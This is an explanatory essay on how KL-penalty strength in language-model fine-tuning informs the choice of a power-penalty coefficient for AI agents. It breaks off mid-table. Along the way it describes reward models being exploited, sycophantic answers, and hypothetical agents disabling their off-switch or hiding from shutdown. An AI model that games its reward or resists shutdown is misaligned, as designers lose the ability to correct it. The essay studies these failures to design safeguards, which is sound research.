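# What tuning the KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning shows about how strong a penalty on AI power should be

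## A penalty on distance from a reference model and a penalty on power

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of fine-tuning a language model so that people prefer its answers. During training, developers usually subtract a penalty from the model's reward. The penalty grows as the model's output moves away from that of the starting model, and the KL coefficient (β) sets the penalty's weight. Some researchers have proposed a penalty of the same form to keep AI agents from gaining power while they pursue a task, weighted by a power-penalty coefficient (λ). Developers have much experience with β, but researchers have tested λ far less, and mostly in small simulated worlds.

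### Where the reward comes from, and why it errs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, and train another network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Then they have the language model write answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

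The reference policy is the language model before this last step. A policy is a rule for producing actions, which here means a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Training maximizes the reward model's score, which is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want.

To turn comparisons into reward scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual one, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In this model, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). The annotator picks A 50% of the time if the gap is 0, and about 88% of the time if it is 2. Developers then find the scores that make the recorded choices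 most probable. The choices determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well.

The preference data are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that annotators in two earlier RLHF projects agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Reward models also pick up features that merely accompany good answers in the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting and sycophantic agreement with the user as typical examples. Lambert describes how, after an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded with admiration to a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data can reinforce this sort of behavior when they overweight supportive answers relative to accurate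 ones. He also mentions models that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which they build text) because of a quirk in the reward model.

Such errors do limited harm while the language model writes the kind of answers that the annotators compared. But optimization moves the model toward whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Lambert distinguishes this problem, known as overoptimization, from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. In overoptimization, the model does improve at the proxy, but the proxy is an imperfect measure, so with enough training the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls.

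### The KL penalty and its optimum

The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from the reference policy. Most RLHF implementations did so as of 2026, according to Lambert. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Fix a prompt, and write p₀(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, and q(y) for the probability that the model in training gives it. Then

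KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Developers average the result over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it gets large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference policy hardly ever gave. If the trained model always gives one particular answer, and the reference policy gave that answer 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. If it instead drops answers that make up half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only log 2 ≈ 0.7 nats. The divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one, because swapping q and p₀ changes its value. Developers can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the model in training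 and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

Training then maximizes the average proxy reward minus the weighted divergence:

J(q) = E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

Korbak and colleagues describe β as setting how much reward it takes to justify a departure of a given size from the starting model. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point, even when moving further away would increase reward.

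A few lines of algebra give the best possible policy under this objective. The KL divergence is itself an average under q, so J(q) is the average of r(y) − β · log( q(y)/p₀(y) ). The reward can go inside the logarithm, because r equals β · log exp(r/β). This gives

J(q) = −β · E_q[ log( q(y) / (p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

The expression p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its actual sum Z, and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

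p_β(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting this back into the objective leaves

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p_β).

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the unique maximum is at q = p_β. This is an old result, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves in the same way for any β above zero and any reward with an upper limit.

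The optimal policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A constant added to every reward cancels in the rescaling, so it doesn't matter that human comparisons leave that constant undetermined. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. An answer that the reference policy would never give still has zero probability, however high its reward.

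Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward. They also argue that the penalty would be needed even if the reward were perfect. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer (or on the few that tie), and the language model loses the variety that made it useful. Researchers have seen the start of such a collapse in tasks including translation, summarization and dialogue. The coefficient β therefore affects both how much damage a wrong reward can do and how much variety the model keeps, and there is no reason to expect one value to be ideal for both.

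### An example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one ordinary and one flawed. The reference policy gives the ordinary answer 99% of the time and the flawed one 1% of the time. The ordinary answer has a proxy reward and a true reward of 1. The flawed answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a proxy reward of 3. (Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the gap of 2 in proxy reward corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that an annotator would choose the flawed answer.) The formula above then gives these optimal policies.

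| KL coefficient β | Share of flawed answers | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.99 | 1.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 4.3 | 2.94 | 0.03 |

The odds of the flawed answer start at 1 to 99, and the penalized optimum multiplies them by exp(2/β). That factor is about 7 at β = 1, about 55 at β = 0.5 and about 3,000 at β = 0.25. Halving β squares the factor, so lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the flawed answer's share of output from about 7% to about 36%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises the share to about 97%.

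In this artificial example, the model has only the flawed answer to gain by moving away from the reference model, so every finite β does worse than no training. In a real run, the model can also find better answers, which is why people lower β.

Still, the arithmetic shows that a safe β depends on how rare the reward model's errors are under the reference policy and how large they are, and designers usually know neither in advance. The flawed answer reaches half of the output at β = 2/log 99, or about 0.44. If its reference probability were one in a million, it would reach half at about 0.14. If the reward model overrated it by more, it would reach half at a higher β.

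Dymetman makes a related complaint about β in a simpler setting with a verifiable reward, where a program checks each answer and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose developers want 90% of answers to pass. If the reference policy passes 10% of the time, they need β ≈ 0.23. If it passes half the time, they need β ≈ 0.45. The same goal requires a coefficient twice as large only because the starting model is better. Dymetman concludes that β conveys little by itself and that it is more meaningful to specify the target pass rate. Developers can do this only when a program can check the answers.

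### A cap in place of a penalty

Developers can also think in terms of a KL budget, a cap on how far the model may move from the reference model, measured in nats. A cap and a matching penalty give the same optimal policy.

To see why, suppose that p_β is k nats from the reference policy. If another policy within k nats had a higher proxy reward, its penalty would be no larger than p_β's, so its J would be higher. But p_β has the highest J of all policies, so it must also have the highest proxy reward possible under a cap of k nats. Conversely, as β falls from very large values toward zero, the optimum's distance from the reference rises steadily from 0 nats to some ceiling, so each cap below the ceiling corresponds to one β. Dymetman works out this correspondence exactly for pass-or-fail rewards and outlines it for bounded rewards in general.

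In the two-answer example, a cap of 0.99 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5. The KL divergence can reach at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, when the model gives the flawed answer every time. A cap above that has the same effect as β = 0.

The correspondence between a cap and a coefficient holds for one reward function and one reference policy at a time. If the proxy rewards in the example doubled to 2 and 6, the cap of 0.99 nats would still produce the same mixture of answers, but the matching coefficient would be β = 1. A designer who had instead fixed β at 0.5 would get the policy in the bottom row of the table. The correspondence also applies to the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

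### A penalty on gaining power

An agent that acts in the world can also have a mistaken reward, and some of the resulting mistakes are permanent. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot. If the designers notice that its reward function is wrong, they can correct it, but that won't undo the damage if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. They may also be unable to correct the robot, because a robot that earns no reward while switched off will, other things being equal, earn more by disabling its off-switch.

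Disabling an off-switch and acquiring money or computing resources are useful for almost any goal, and in that sense they are ways of gaining power. If a penalty discouraged an agent from gaining power, designers could get the task reward wrong and still be able to fix it, without having to foresee every way it might be wrong.

Turning this into a formula requires a measure of power, and attainable utility is a candidate. An agent's attainable utility for a given goal is the most reward it could obtain for that goal from its present state. If an agent's attainable utility rises for many unrelated goals at once, it has gained power in a fairly plain sense. Turner and colleagues introduced the measure to limit side effects of all kinds, and their penalty covers losses of ability as well as gains.

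Their method, attainable utility preservation, works as follows. Besides the task reward R, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for some other goal the agent might have had. The correct goal need not be among them. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the attainable utility for auxiliary goal i after the agent takes action a in state s, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) for the same quantity after the agent does nothing for one step. The penalty adds up the changes:

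Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

In the basic version Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty is roughly a proportional change in what the agent could achieve. (Other ways of normalizing exist, and the choice matters when the task reward grows.)

The penalty's effect depends heavily on what the agent's behavior is compared with. If the agent compared the world with its starting state, it would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted leads to stranger behavior. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. In the world without the robot the vase breaks, so the robot keeps being penalized while the vase is intact, and it does best to collect its reward and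 then put the vase back on the belt. Their own version makes a new comparison between acting and not acting at every step, so it penalizes the rescue only once and never penalizes doing nothing.

The penalty uses an absolute value so that it also applies when the robot avoids being shut down. A robot that hides from the people who want to shut it down has higher attainable utility than it would if it were off, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

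Even so, the comparison has to cover enough future steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running, and each future step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before, the default value Turner and colleagues used. If the agent can disable its off-switch now or one step later, disabling it now changes attainable utility by only 1 compared with waiting a step, but by 250 compared with being shut down.

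The difference showed up in their experiments, which used five small gridworlds (simulated rooms made of squares), 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions, and usually λ = 0.67. The one-step version of the method disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1. A version that planned nine steps ahead did not disable it, and got the best available outcome in all five worlds.

In the same gridworlds, a λ above 1 was too large, because the one-step agent never finished the task. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing further for any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, so the net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

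### What one coefficient could teach about the other

Both formulas take a reward that the designers do not fully trust and subtract a coefficient times a measure of how far the AI departs from a baseline they consider safe. The baseline is the reference policy for the KL penalty and inaction for the power penalty. The two measures are quite different. An answer can be harmless even if it is very improbable under the reference policy, while an action that looks routine can give an agent a great deal of power.

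Neither formula specifies a value for its coefficient. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian reading of the KL penalty offers limited guidance on choosing settings for RLHF experiments. Turner and colleagues suggest that λ "loosely" expresses how far the designers believe the task reward might be wrong, but this interpretation is not a procedure for choosing λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list the lack of a principled way to choose λ to meet a given safety target among the main limitations of attainable utility preservation.

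There is a body of theory about β, the strength of the KL penalty, and it has been tested in many training runs on real language models. The penalty on power has been tested less. What can we learn from β about how strong to make the penalty on power?

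## How the KL coefficient is chosen in practice

Developers choose β by trial and error. They train with several fixed values and keep the run they like best, or they let β change during training, either on a schedule or in response to how far the model has moved from the reference model. Published values for training with learned reward models include 0.03, 0.1 and 0.4. In recent work on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, researchers have used 0.005 or less, and some have dropped the penalty.

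### Fixed values and sweeps

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize text and to continue stories in a given style. In the summarization tasks, they fixed the KL coefficient β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

They first rescaled the reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference policy's answers, so β is the penalty per nat of divergence, measured in standard deviations of reward. At β = 0.1, a model that has moved 10 nats must gain one standard deviation of reward to offset the penalty. At β = 0.03, it must gain only 0.3. Without rescaling, two projects could both report β = 0.1 while applying penalties of very different strength.

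When developers sweep over several KL coefficients, the proxy reward is a poor guide for choosing among them, because the best achievable proxy reward goes up whenever the penalty gets weaker. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached a higher reward with no KL control than the paper's own penalized method did, but its KL divergence was also much higher. The reward came from a reward model, so the higher score doesn't show whether the answers were better.

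*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched over starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded any run that finished with a KL divergence above 20. In the researchers' experience, larger divergences went along with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The limit of 20 is a rule of thumb from one project, but it at least excludes runs that score well only on the reward model.

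### Holding the divergence near a target

Ziegler and colleagues found a practical problem with a fixed β. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and had a controller adjust β during training. At each update, the controller computes

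e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

and then sets

β_new = β_old · (1 + 0.1 · e).

KL is the model's current divergence from the reference policy, and e is the relative error, which the controller clips to between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the target is 6 nats. At 6.6 nats, the relative error is 0.1 and β goes up by 1%. At 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β goes up by 2%. If the divergence is below the target, β falls by the same rule. No update can change β by more than 2%, so one noisy measurement does little harm, but doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

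Ziegler and colleagues set the KL target at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token.

The controller enforces a KL budget, so the user doesn't have to work out which β suits the scale of the reward, but still needs a reason to choose 10 nats over 5 or 20. Ziegler and colleagues found that a larger divergence brought higher reward but less natural text, so the choice depends partly on how much unnatural text is acceptable. A target also limits only how far the model moves, and when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a small move may be enough to exploit them.

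Models at the same KL divergence from the reference policy can also earn different amounts of reward. In one experiment, the reward was a sentiment classifier's score, which the researchers could compute for any text. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by sampling continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their models were well short of this optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. So a model at 10 nats early in training may earn much less reward than it would at 10 nats later.

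Adaptive controllers can also fail. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, PPO with an adaptive controller that started at β = 0.05 gained reward at first, then began to lose it partway through training. The paper attributes the decline to the model having moved so far from its starting point that the penalty came to dominate the reward. Delay may have contributed, since this kind of controller keeps raising β while the divergence is above target, even if the divergence is already falling.

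A more recent method, described in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives each training example its own β. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, normally using the same β for every pair throughout training. The new method checks how the model's implied preference between the two answers would change if β were slightly larger or smaller, and adjusts β for that pair when the change runs consistently in one direction. The paper reports better results on general chatbot benchmarks than with other ways of relaxing the penalty. These benchmarks measure answer quality, so the results are evidence that a single β is inefficient, but weaker evidence about which β is safe.

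### The case for dropping the penalty

Unlike a reward model, a rule that compares a final answer with the correct one stays reliable on unfamiliar text. It checks only the answer, so strange reasoning doesn't affect the result, and there is no learned model to exploit. If errors in the reward model were the only reason for the KL penalty, developers using this kind of verifiable reward could do without it.

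Dymetman notes that the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), includes a KL penalty, but that some researchers in 2025 argued for dropping it as needlessly conservative for models that write out long chains of reasoning. The penalty grows with length because the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. If a model moves by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 0.24 nats over a 24-token continuation and about 31 nats over a 3,072-token solution. At β = 0.1, the long solution would incur a penalty of 3.1, which is more than the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer if those earn 1 and 0. At β = 0.001, the penalty would be 0.03.

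Recent papers do use values that small. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with β = 0.001 for PPO, 0.005 for GRPO and 0 for its own algorithm. *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001 to train translation models that reason before they translate.

The difference in length and GRPO's rescaling of the reward both make these figures hard to compare directly, so they don't by themselves show that penalties are now a hundred times weaker than in 2019. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap between right and wrong becomes 2. If only one of eight is right, the standard deviation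 is about 0.33 and the gap becomes about 3. The same β is therefore a weaker penalty on prompts the model usually gets wrong than on those it gets right half the time.

The argument for dropping the penalty also depends on whether the rule checks what the designers want, and a program can compute a score that doesn't measure this. Ye and colleagues found this problem with COMET and a related metric, which score how well a translation keeps the meaning of the original. When they rewarded the model only for these scores, the scores rose while BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell rapidly. The model was writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source text. To address this, they added BLEU to the reward.

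*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model that looks up documents give the same answer however a user phrases a question. The researchers rewarded each answer for its similarity to the answers given to paraphrases of the question. They added a reward for overlap with a known correct answer only for short factual questions, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B without a KL penalty. That model was more consistent and more accurate than the baselines.

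Open-ended questions that need long answers have no single correct answer to compare with, so the researchers rewarded the model only for answering paraphrases of the same question similarly. A model could earn a high score by giving the same vague answer to every paraphrase. This reward is still a simple formula, but it doesn't depend on whether the answer is good, so the case for dropping the KL penalty is much weaker.

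### Training with and without it

Xu and colleagues tested the penalty directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics, on 7,500 problems with β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. For each setting, the table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems the model solves with a single answer, and pass@256, the percentage for which at least one of 256 sampled answers is right. Pass@256 measures how much useful variety the model keeps.

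| Benchmark | β = 0 | β = 0.0005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2 / 96.6 | 76.8 / 96.0 | 76.3 / 96.3 |
| Olympiad | 38.6 / 75.3 | 38.0 / 74.5 | 37.4 / 74.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1 / 76.8 | 29.2 / 76.4 | 28.5 / 76.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2 / 57.1 | 10.3 / 57.1 | 10.0 / 56.6 |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5 / 81.3 | 60.8 / 81.3 | 60.1 / 81.3 |

Removing the penalty raised pass@1 by 0.9 to 1.6 points compared with β = 0.001, and it didn't reduce pass@256 on any benchmark. The direction is the same on all five benchmarks, but they all test the same three settings, and the paper gives one figure per setting without showing how results vary across seeds. The researchers also saw performance decline noticeably at β = 0 when training continued for hundreds of gradient steps. They still recommend β = 0, which works if someone stops training before that decline.

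Their algorithm is also unusual in that, when half the answers in a group are right, it pushes down each wrong answer about three times as hard as it pushes up each right one. Pushing down wrong answers spreads their probability over alternatives that were already likely under the model, whereas pushing up right answers concentrates probability on the few that came up in training. Xu and colleagues say this is why their algorithm depends less on a KL penalty than PPO and GRPO do.

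Their comparison with other algorithms supports this. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that they ran without a KL penalty, reduced the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its output is) to nearly zero and lowered its pass@256 on MATH from 96.7% to 92.3%. A variant that gives right answers a tenth of the weight, also run without a penalty, scored 96.6%. PPO and GRPO, run with small penalties, scored 94.8% and 94.7%. In these runs, the way the algorithm weighted right and wrong answers mattered more for variety than whether it had a small KL penalty.

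A different experiment supported keeping some penalty at first. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn questions into database queries, with a reward based mainly on whether the query returned the right rows. They compared two runs of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. One kept β at 0 throughout, while the other used 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 after that.

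The scheduled run was 2.09 points more accurate using the model's single most likely answer, and 1.96 points more accurate using a majority vote over 16 answers. That is a large part of the total gain from reinforcement learning on this model, which was 3.33 points, from 65.12% to 68.45%. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell about half as fast and the model was still improving after step 100.

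Kakkar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the slower loss of entropy, which leaves the model more room to explore. They didn't compare the schedule with a constant small β, so we can't tell whether the decay itself helped. The result may also be weak evidence about larger models. Their 31-billion-parameter model started with an entropy of only 0.17, compared with 0.40 for the small one, and gained less from training.

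These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. Both groups trained on answers that a program could check, so neither used the penalty mainly to protect against a faulty reward model. One group's algorithm preserved variety by itself and did slightly better without the penalty, while the other's lost variety quickly and benefited from a small, temporary penalty.

In the translation experiments, Ye and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on a model that had not been taught to reason about translations. Its reasoning quickly shrank to 100 tokens or fewer, with or without the KL penalty. Three stock sentences made up about 73% of its reasoning when it translated from Chinese to English. The researchers fixed this by fine-tuning the model on about 7,000 examples of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. A KL penalty can only hold a model near its starting point,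 which doesn't help if the starting point lacks the wanted behavior.

### Why a tiny β differs from zero

Dymetman shows that for pass-or-fail rewards, β = 0.001 and β = 0 give objectives with quite different solutions. At β = 0, every policy that always passes gets the same score, so a model that uses 100 correct solutions does no better than one that always repeats the same solution. With any β above zero, the penalty favors whichever of these policies is closest to the reference policy. Dymetman calls that policy the filtered model. It is the reference policy with all the failing answers removed and the relative frequencies of the passing answers unchanged. As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model.

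So in theory, a tiny β would give developers perfect accuracy and as much variety as accuracy allows. But real networks generally can't represent the filtered model exactly, because they always leave some probability on wrong answers. Training can therefore reach only imperfect models, and a small β steers it toward bad ones.

Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them valid. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and mixes the valid answers in nearly the same proportions as the reference policy. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference policy are about 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The repetitive policy has 0.05 more reward and 0.78 nats more divergence, so it scores higher on the objective whenever the KL coefficient β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. The exact threshold is specific to this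 example, but in general, as β falls, a small gain in accuracy comes to outweigh a large loss of variety. Dymetman argues that this drives the model toward a handful of answers.

This helps explain why PPO and GRPO lost variety in the mathematics experiments despite having a penalty. It also means that the small early penalty in Kakkar and colleagues' experiment probably helped by slowing the model's change during training, since β ended at zero and the final objective no longer had a tie-breaker.

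A loss of variety can do lasting damage even when the reward is exactly right. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models on text puzzles and then applied GRPO without a KL penalty. In the puzzles, a familiar tool usually works, but after it fails twice the better choice is to switch to another. When the models had seen this switch in at most one of every 232 such decisions in earlier training, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead cut the small probability they gave to switching by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, so the behavior was still recoverable. The researchers didn't test whether a penalty would have preserved it.

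### Different jobs, different values

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for their KL penalty. It kept the model's output varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because the researchers asked human judges only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The last of these reasons applies even if the reward can't be gamed. In the experiment with the sentiment classifier, the classifier's score was exactly what the researchers wanted to maximize. They still needed the penalty, because a model that maximized the score without constraint would have written incoherent text. Similarly, a rule that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't check whether the working is readable.

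A β that keeps text fluent may still not prevent a model from exploiting the reward. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizing models wrote readable summaries by copying whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Human judges preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 84% and 96% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers suspected that the judges were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that the models had learned to satisfy that test. Copying did make the summaries much more accurate, but the researchers had hoped for a different kind of summary, and the KL penalty did not prevent the copying.

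Training stability can also affect the choice of β. Xu and colleagues got their best scores at β = 0 but saw performance fall when they trained for too long. A developer who sees such a decline might raise β, lower the learning rate or stop earlier. If raising β works, the new value reflects how much restraint that algorithm needed over that many steps, not how much the reward can be trusted.

A penalty on power is meant to limit the harm from a mistaken task reward. The mathematics experiments support a very small β, or none, but their reward was close to what the designers wanted, and the main drawbacks of moving away from the reference policy were lost variety and unstable training. An agent's designers can't assume that a task reward they don't fully trust is this close to what they want, so these results give them no reason to choose a small λ. The older β values come from work with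 learned reward models, which is closer to the agent designers' problem, but researchers chose those values partly to keep short pieces of text readable.

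## The view that a safe penalty strength can be found by starting strict and relaxing

Designers who don't know how far to trust a task reward could begin with a power-penalty coefficient λ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) suggests this for attainable utility preservation because it reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. But one small reduction in λ could take the agent straight from doing too little to doing something catastrophic. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), which Turner wrote under his online name, proves that careful designers can avoid this if catastrophic plans have much more impact than reasonable ones, and works out how much more is enough.

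### Two ways to limit impact

The argument concerns an agent that chooses from a finite list of plans. Each plan has a utility u, which measures how well it achieves the goal the designers specified, and an impact I, which is zero or more. For attainable utility preservation, u would be the plan's total discounted reward and I its total discounted penalty before multiplying by λ. The specified goal is imperfect, so a catastrophic plan can have a very high utility.

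The designers set an impact allowance, R, and can apply it in two ways. Under a constraint, the agent picks the plan with the highest utility among those with I ≤ R. Under a scaled penalty, it picks the plan that maximizes

u − I/R.

The scaled penalty is the power penalty with λ = 1/R, so a small allowance means a large λ, and relaxing the penalty means raising R. R is an amount of impact in the constrained version, but in the scaled version it is an exchange rate between impact and utility. At R = 5, the agent will accept up to five more units of impact for one more unit of utility.

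TurnTrout illustrates the scaled version with odd jobs, where pay is the utility and hours are the impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, tending a garden pays $15 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. A worker who values an hour at more than $20 stays at home, and below $20 mowing becomes worthwhile. Although the newspaper route pays $11.25 an hour, the worker switches to it only when an hour is worth less than about $8.33, because it pays just $25 more than mowing for three more hours. If an hour is worth $10, for example, mowing leaves a net gain of $10 and the route leaves $5. The worker never tends the garden because it pays less than mowing for the same time.

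The same comparison works for any two plans. Suppose plan b has more utility than plan a and at least as much impact. The agent prefers b when u(b) − I(b)/R is greater than u(a) − I(a)/R, which rearranges to

R > ( I(b) − I(a) ) / ( u(b) − u(a) ).

So one plan overtakes another when the allowance exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility.

When R is close to zero, the agent chooses the best of the plans with the least impact, which is often to do nothing. As R grows, the agent switches to plans with more utility and more impact, and it never returns to an earlier plan. Each switch adds more impact per unit of utility gained than the one before. The essay's title refers to this pattern of taking the low-hanging fruit first.

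The agent's final switch is to the plan with the highest utility. Because the list of plans is finite, there is some allowance beyond which no plan overtakes another and the penalty no longer affects the choice. The agent then simply maximizes a goal that its designers didn't trust. Relaxing the penalty is therefore safe only if there is a range of R in which the agent is already useful and not yet catastrophic, and the designers stop in time.

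### How wide the safe range is

TurnTrout measures that range with a buffer, α. Suppose the agent will have reached a reasonable plan by allowance R₁, and no catastrophic plan can be the best one below R₂. The plans have a buffer of α if R₂ is at least (1 + α) times R₁. With a buffer of 1, for example, designers at R₁ could almost double the allowance before a catastrophe became possible.

If utility always lies between 0 and 1, the following condition guarantees a buffer of α:

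I_cat / I_reas ≥ (1 + α) / (u_high − u_low).

I_cat is the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan, and I_reas is the largest impact of any reasonable plan. (Plans that do no better than another plan with less impact don't count.) The best reasonable plan has utility u_high and the worst has utility u_low.

The condition follows from applying the overtaking rule twice. Doing nothing has zero impact and a utility of at least 0, and a catastrophe has a utility of at most 1, so no catastrophe can overtake doing nothing until R reaches I_cat. The best reasonable plan has a utility more than u_high − u_low above that of every plan with utility below u_low, and its impact is at most I_reas greater than theirs. It has therefore overtaken all of them by the time R reaches I_reas / (u_high − u_low). Dividing I_cat by this value gives the condition.

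In TurnTrout's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the utilities of reasonable plans span 0.3. Since 10 × 0.3 = 3, the buffer is 2. If the largest reasonable impact is 1 unit, the agent reaches a reasonable plan by R ≈ 3.3, and no catastrophe is possible until R = 10. Any coefficient λ between 0.1 and 0.3 is therefore both useful and safe. Designers with reliable estimates of the two impacts and the two utilities could pick a λ in this range without searching for it.

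A refined version of the theorem gives a wider range, because a catastrophe has to overtake the reasonable plans as well as inaction. Suppose the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4. A catastrophe can have at most 0.6 more utility than that plan and has at least 9 more units of impact, so it can't overtake the plan until R reaches 9/0.6 = 15, which is 4.5 times 3.33.

TurnTrout reports this as a buffer of 4.5, but in the theorem the ratio equals 1 + α, so the buffer is 3.5. One of the essay's exercises is consistent with this reading. The required buffer there is 2.6, reasonable plans have utilities from 0.5 to 0.7, and the stated answer is that catastrophes must have at least 10 times the impact. The formula gives 9 × 0.2/0.5 = 3.6, which is 1 + 2.6. The error matters little in practice, since TurnTrout considers even a buffer of 2 probably more than necessary. The true margin in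 the example is also wider than either 3.5 or 4.5, because a catastrophe must also overtake the best reasonable plan, which has a utility of 0.7, and it can't do so before R = 9/0.3 = 30.

If a constraint replaces the scaled penalty, the buffer depends only on the plans' impacts. If catastrophes have 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, the allowance can grow tenfold between permitting reasonable plans and permitting catastrophes, which is a buffer of 9.

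### A reasonable plan that no penalty selects

When catastrophes don't have enough extra impact, an agent under the scaled penalty may never choose the reasonable plan, whatever the allowance. In the made-up example below, the designers want the full job. The last three columns give each plan's utility minus its penalty at different allowances.

| Plan | Utility | Impact | R = 5 | R = 9 | R = 12 |
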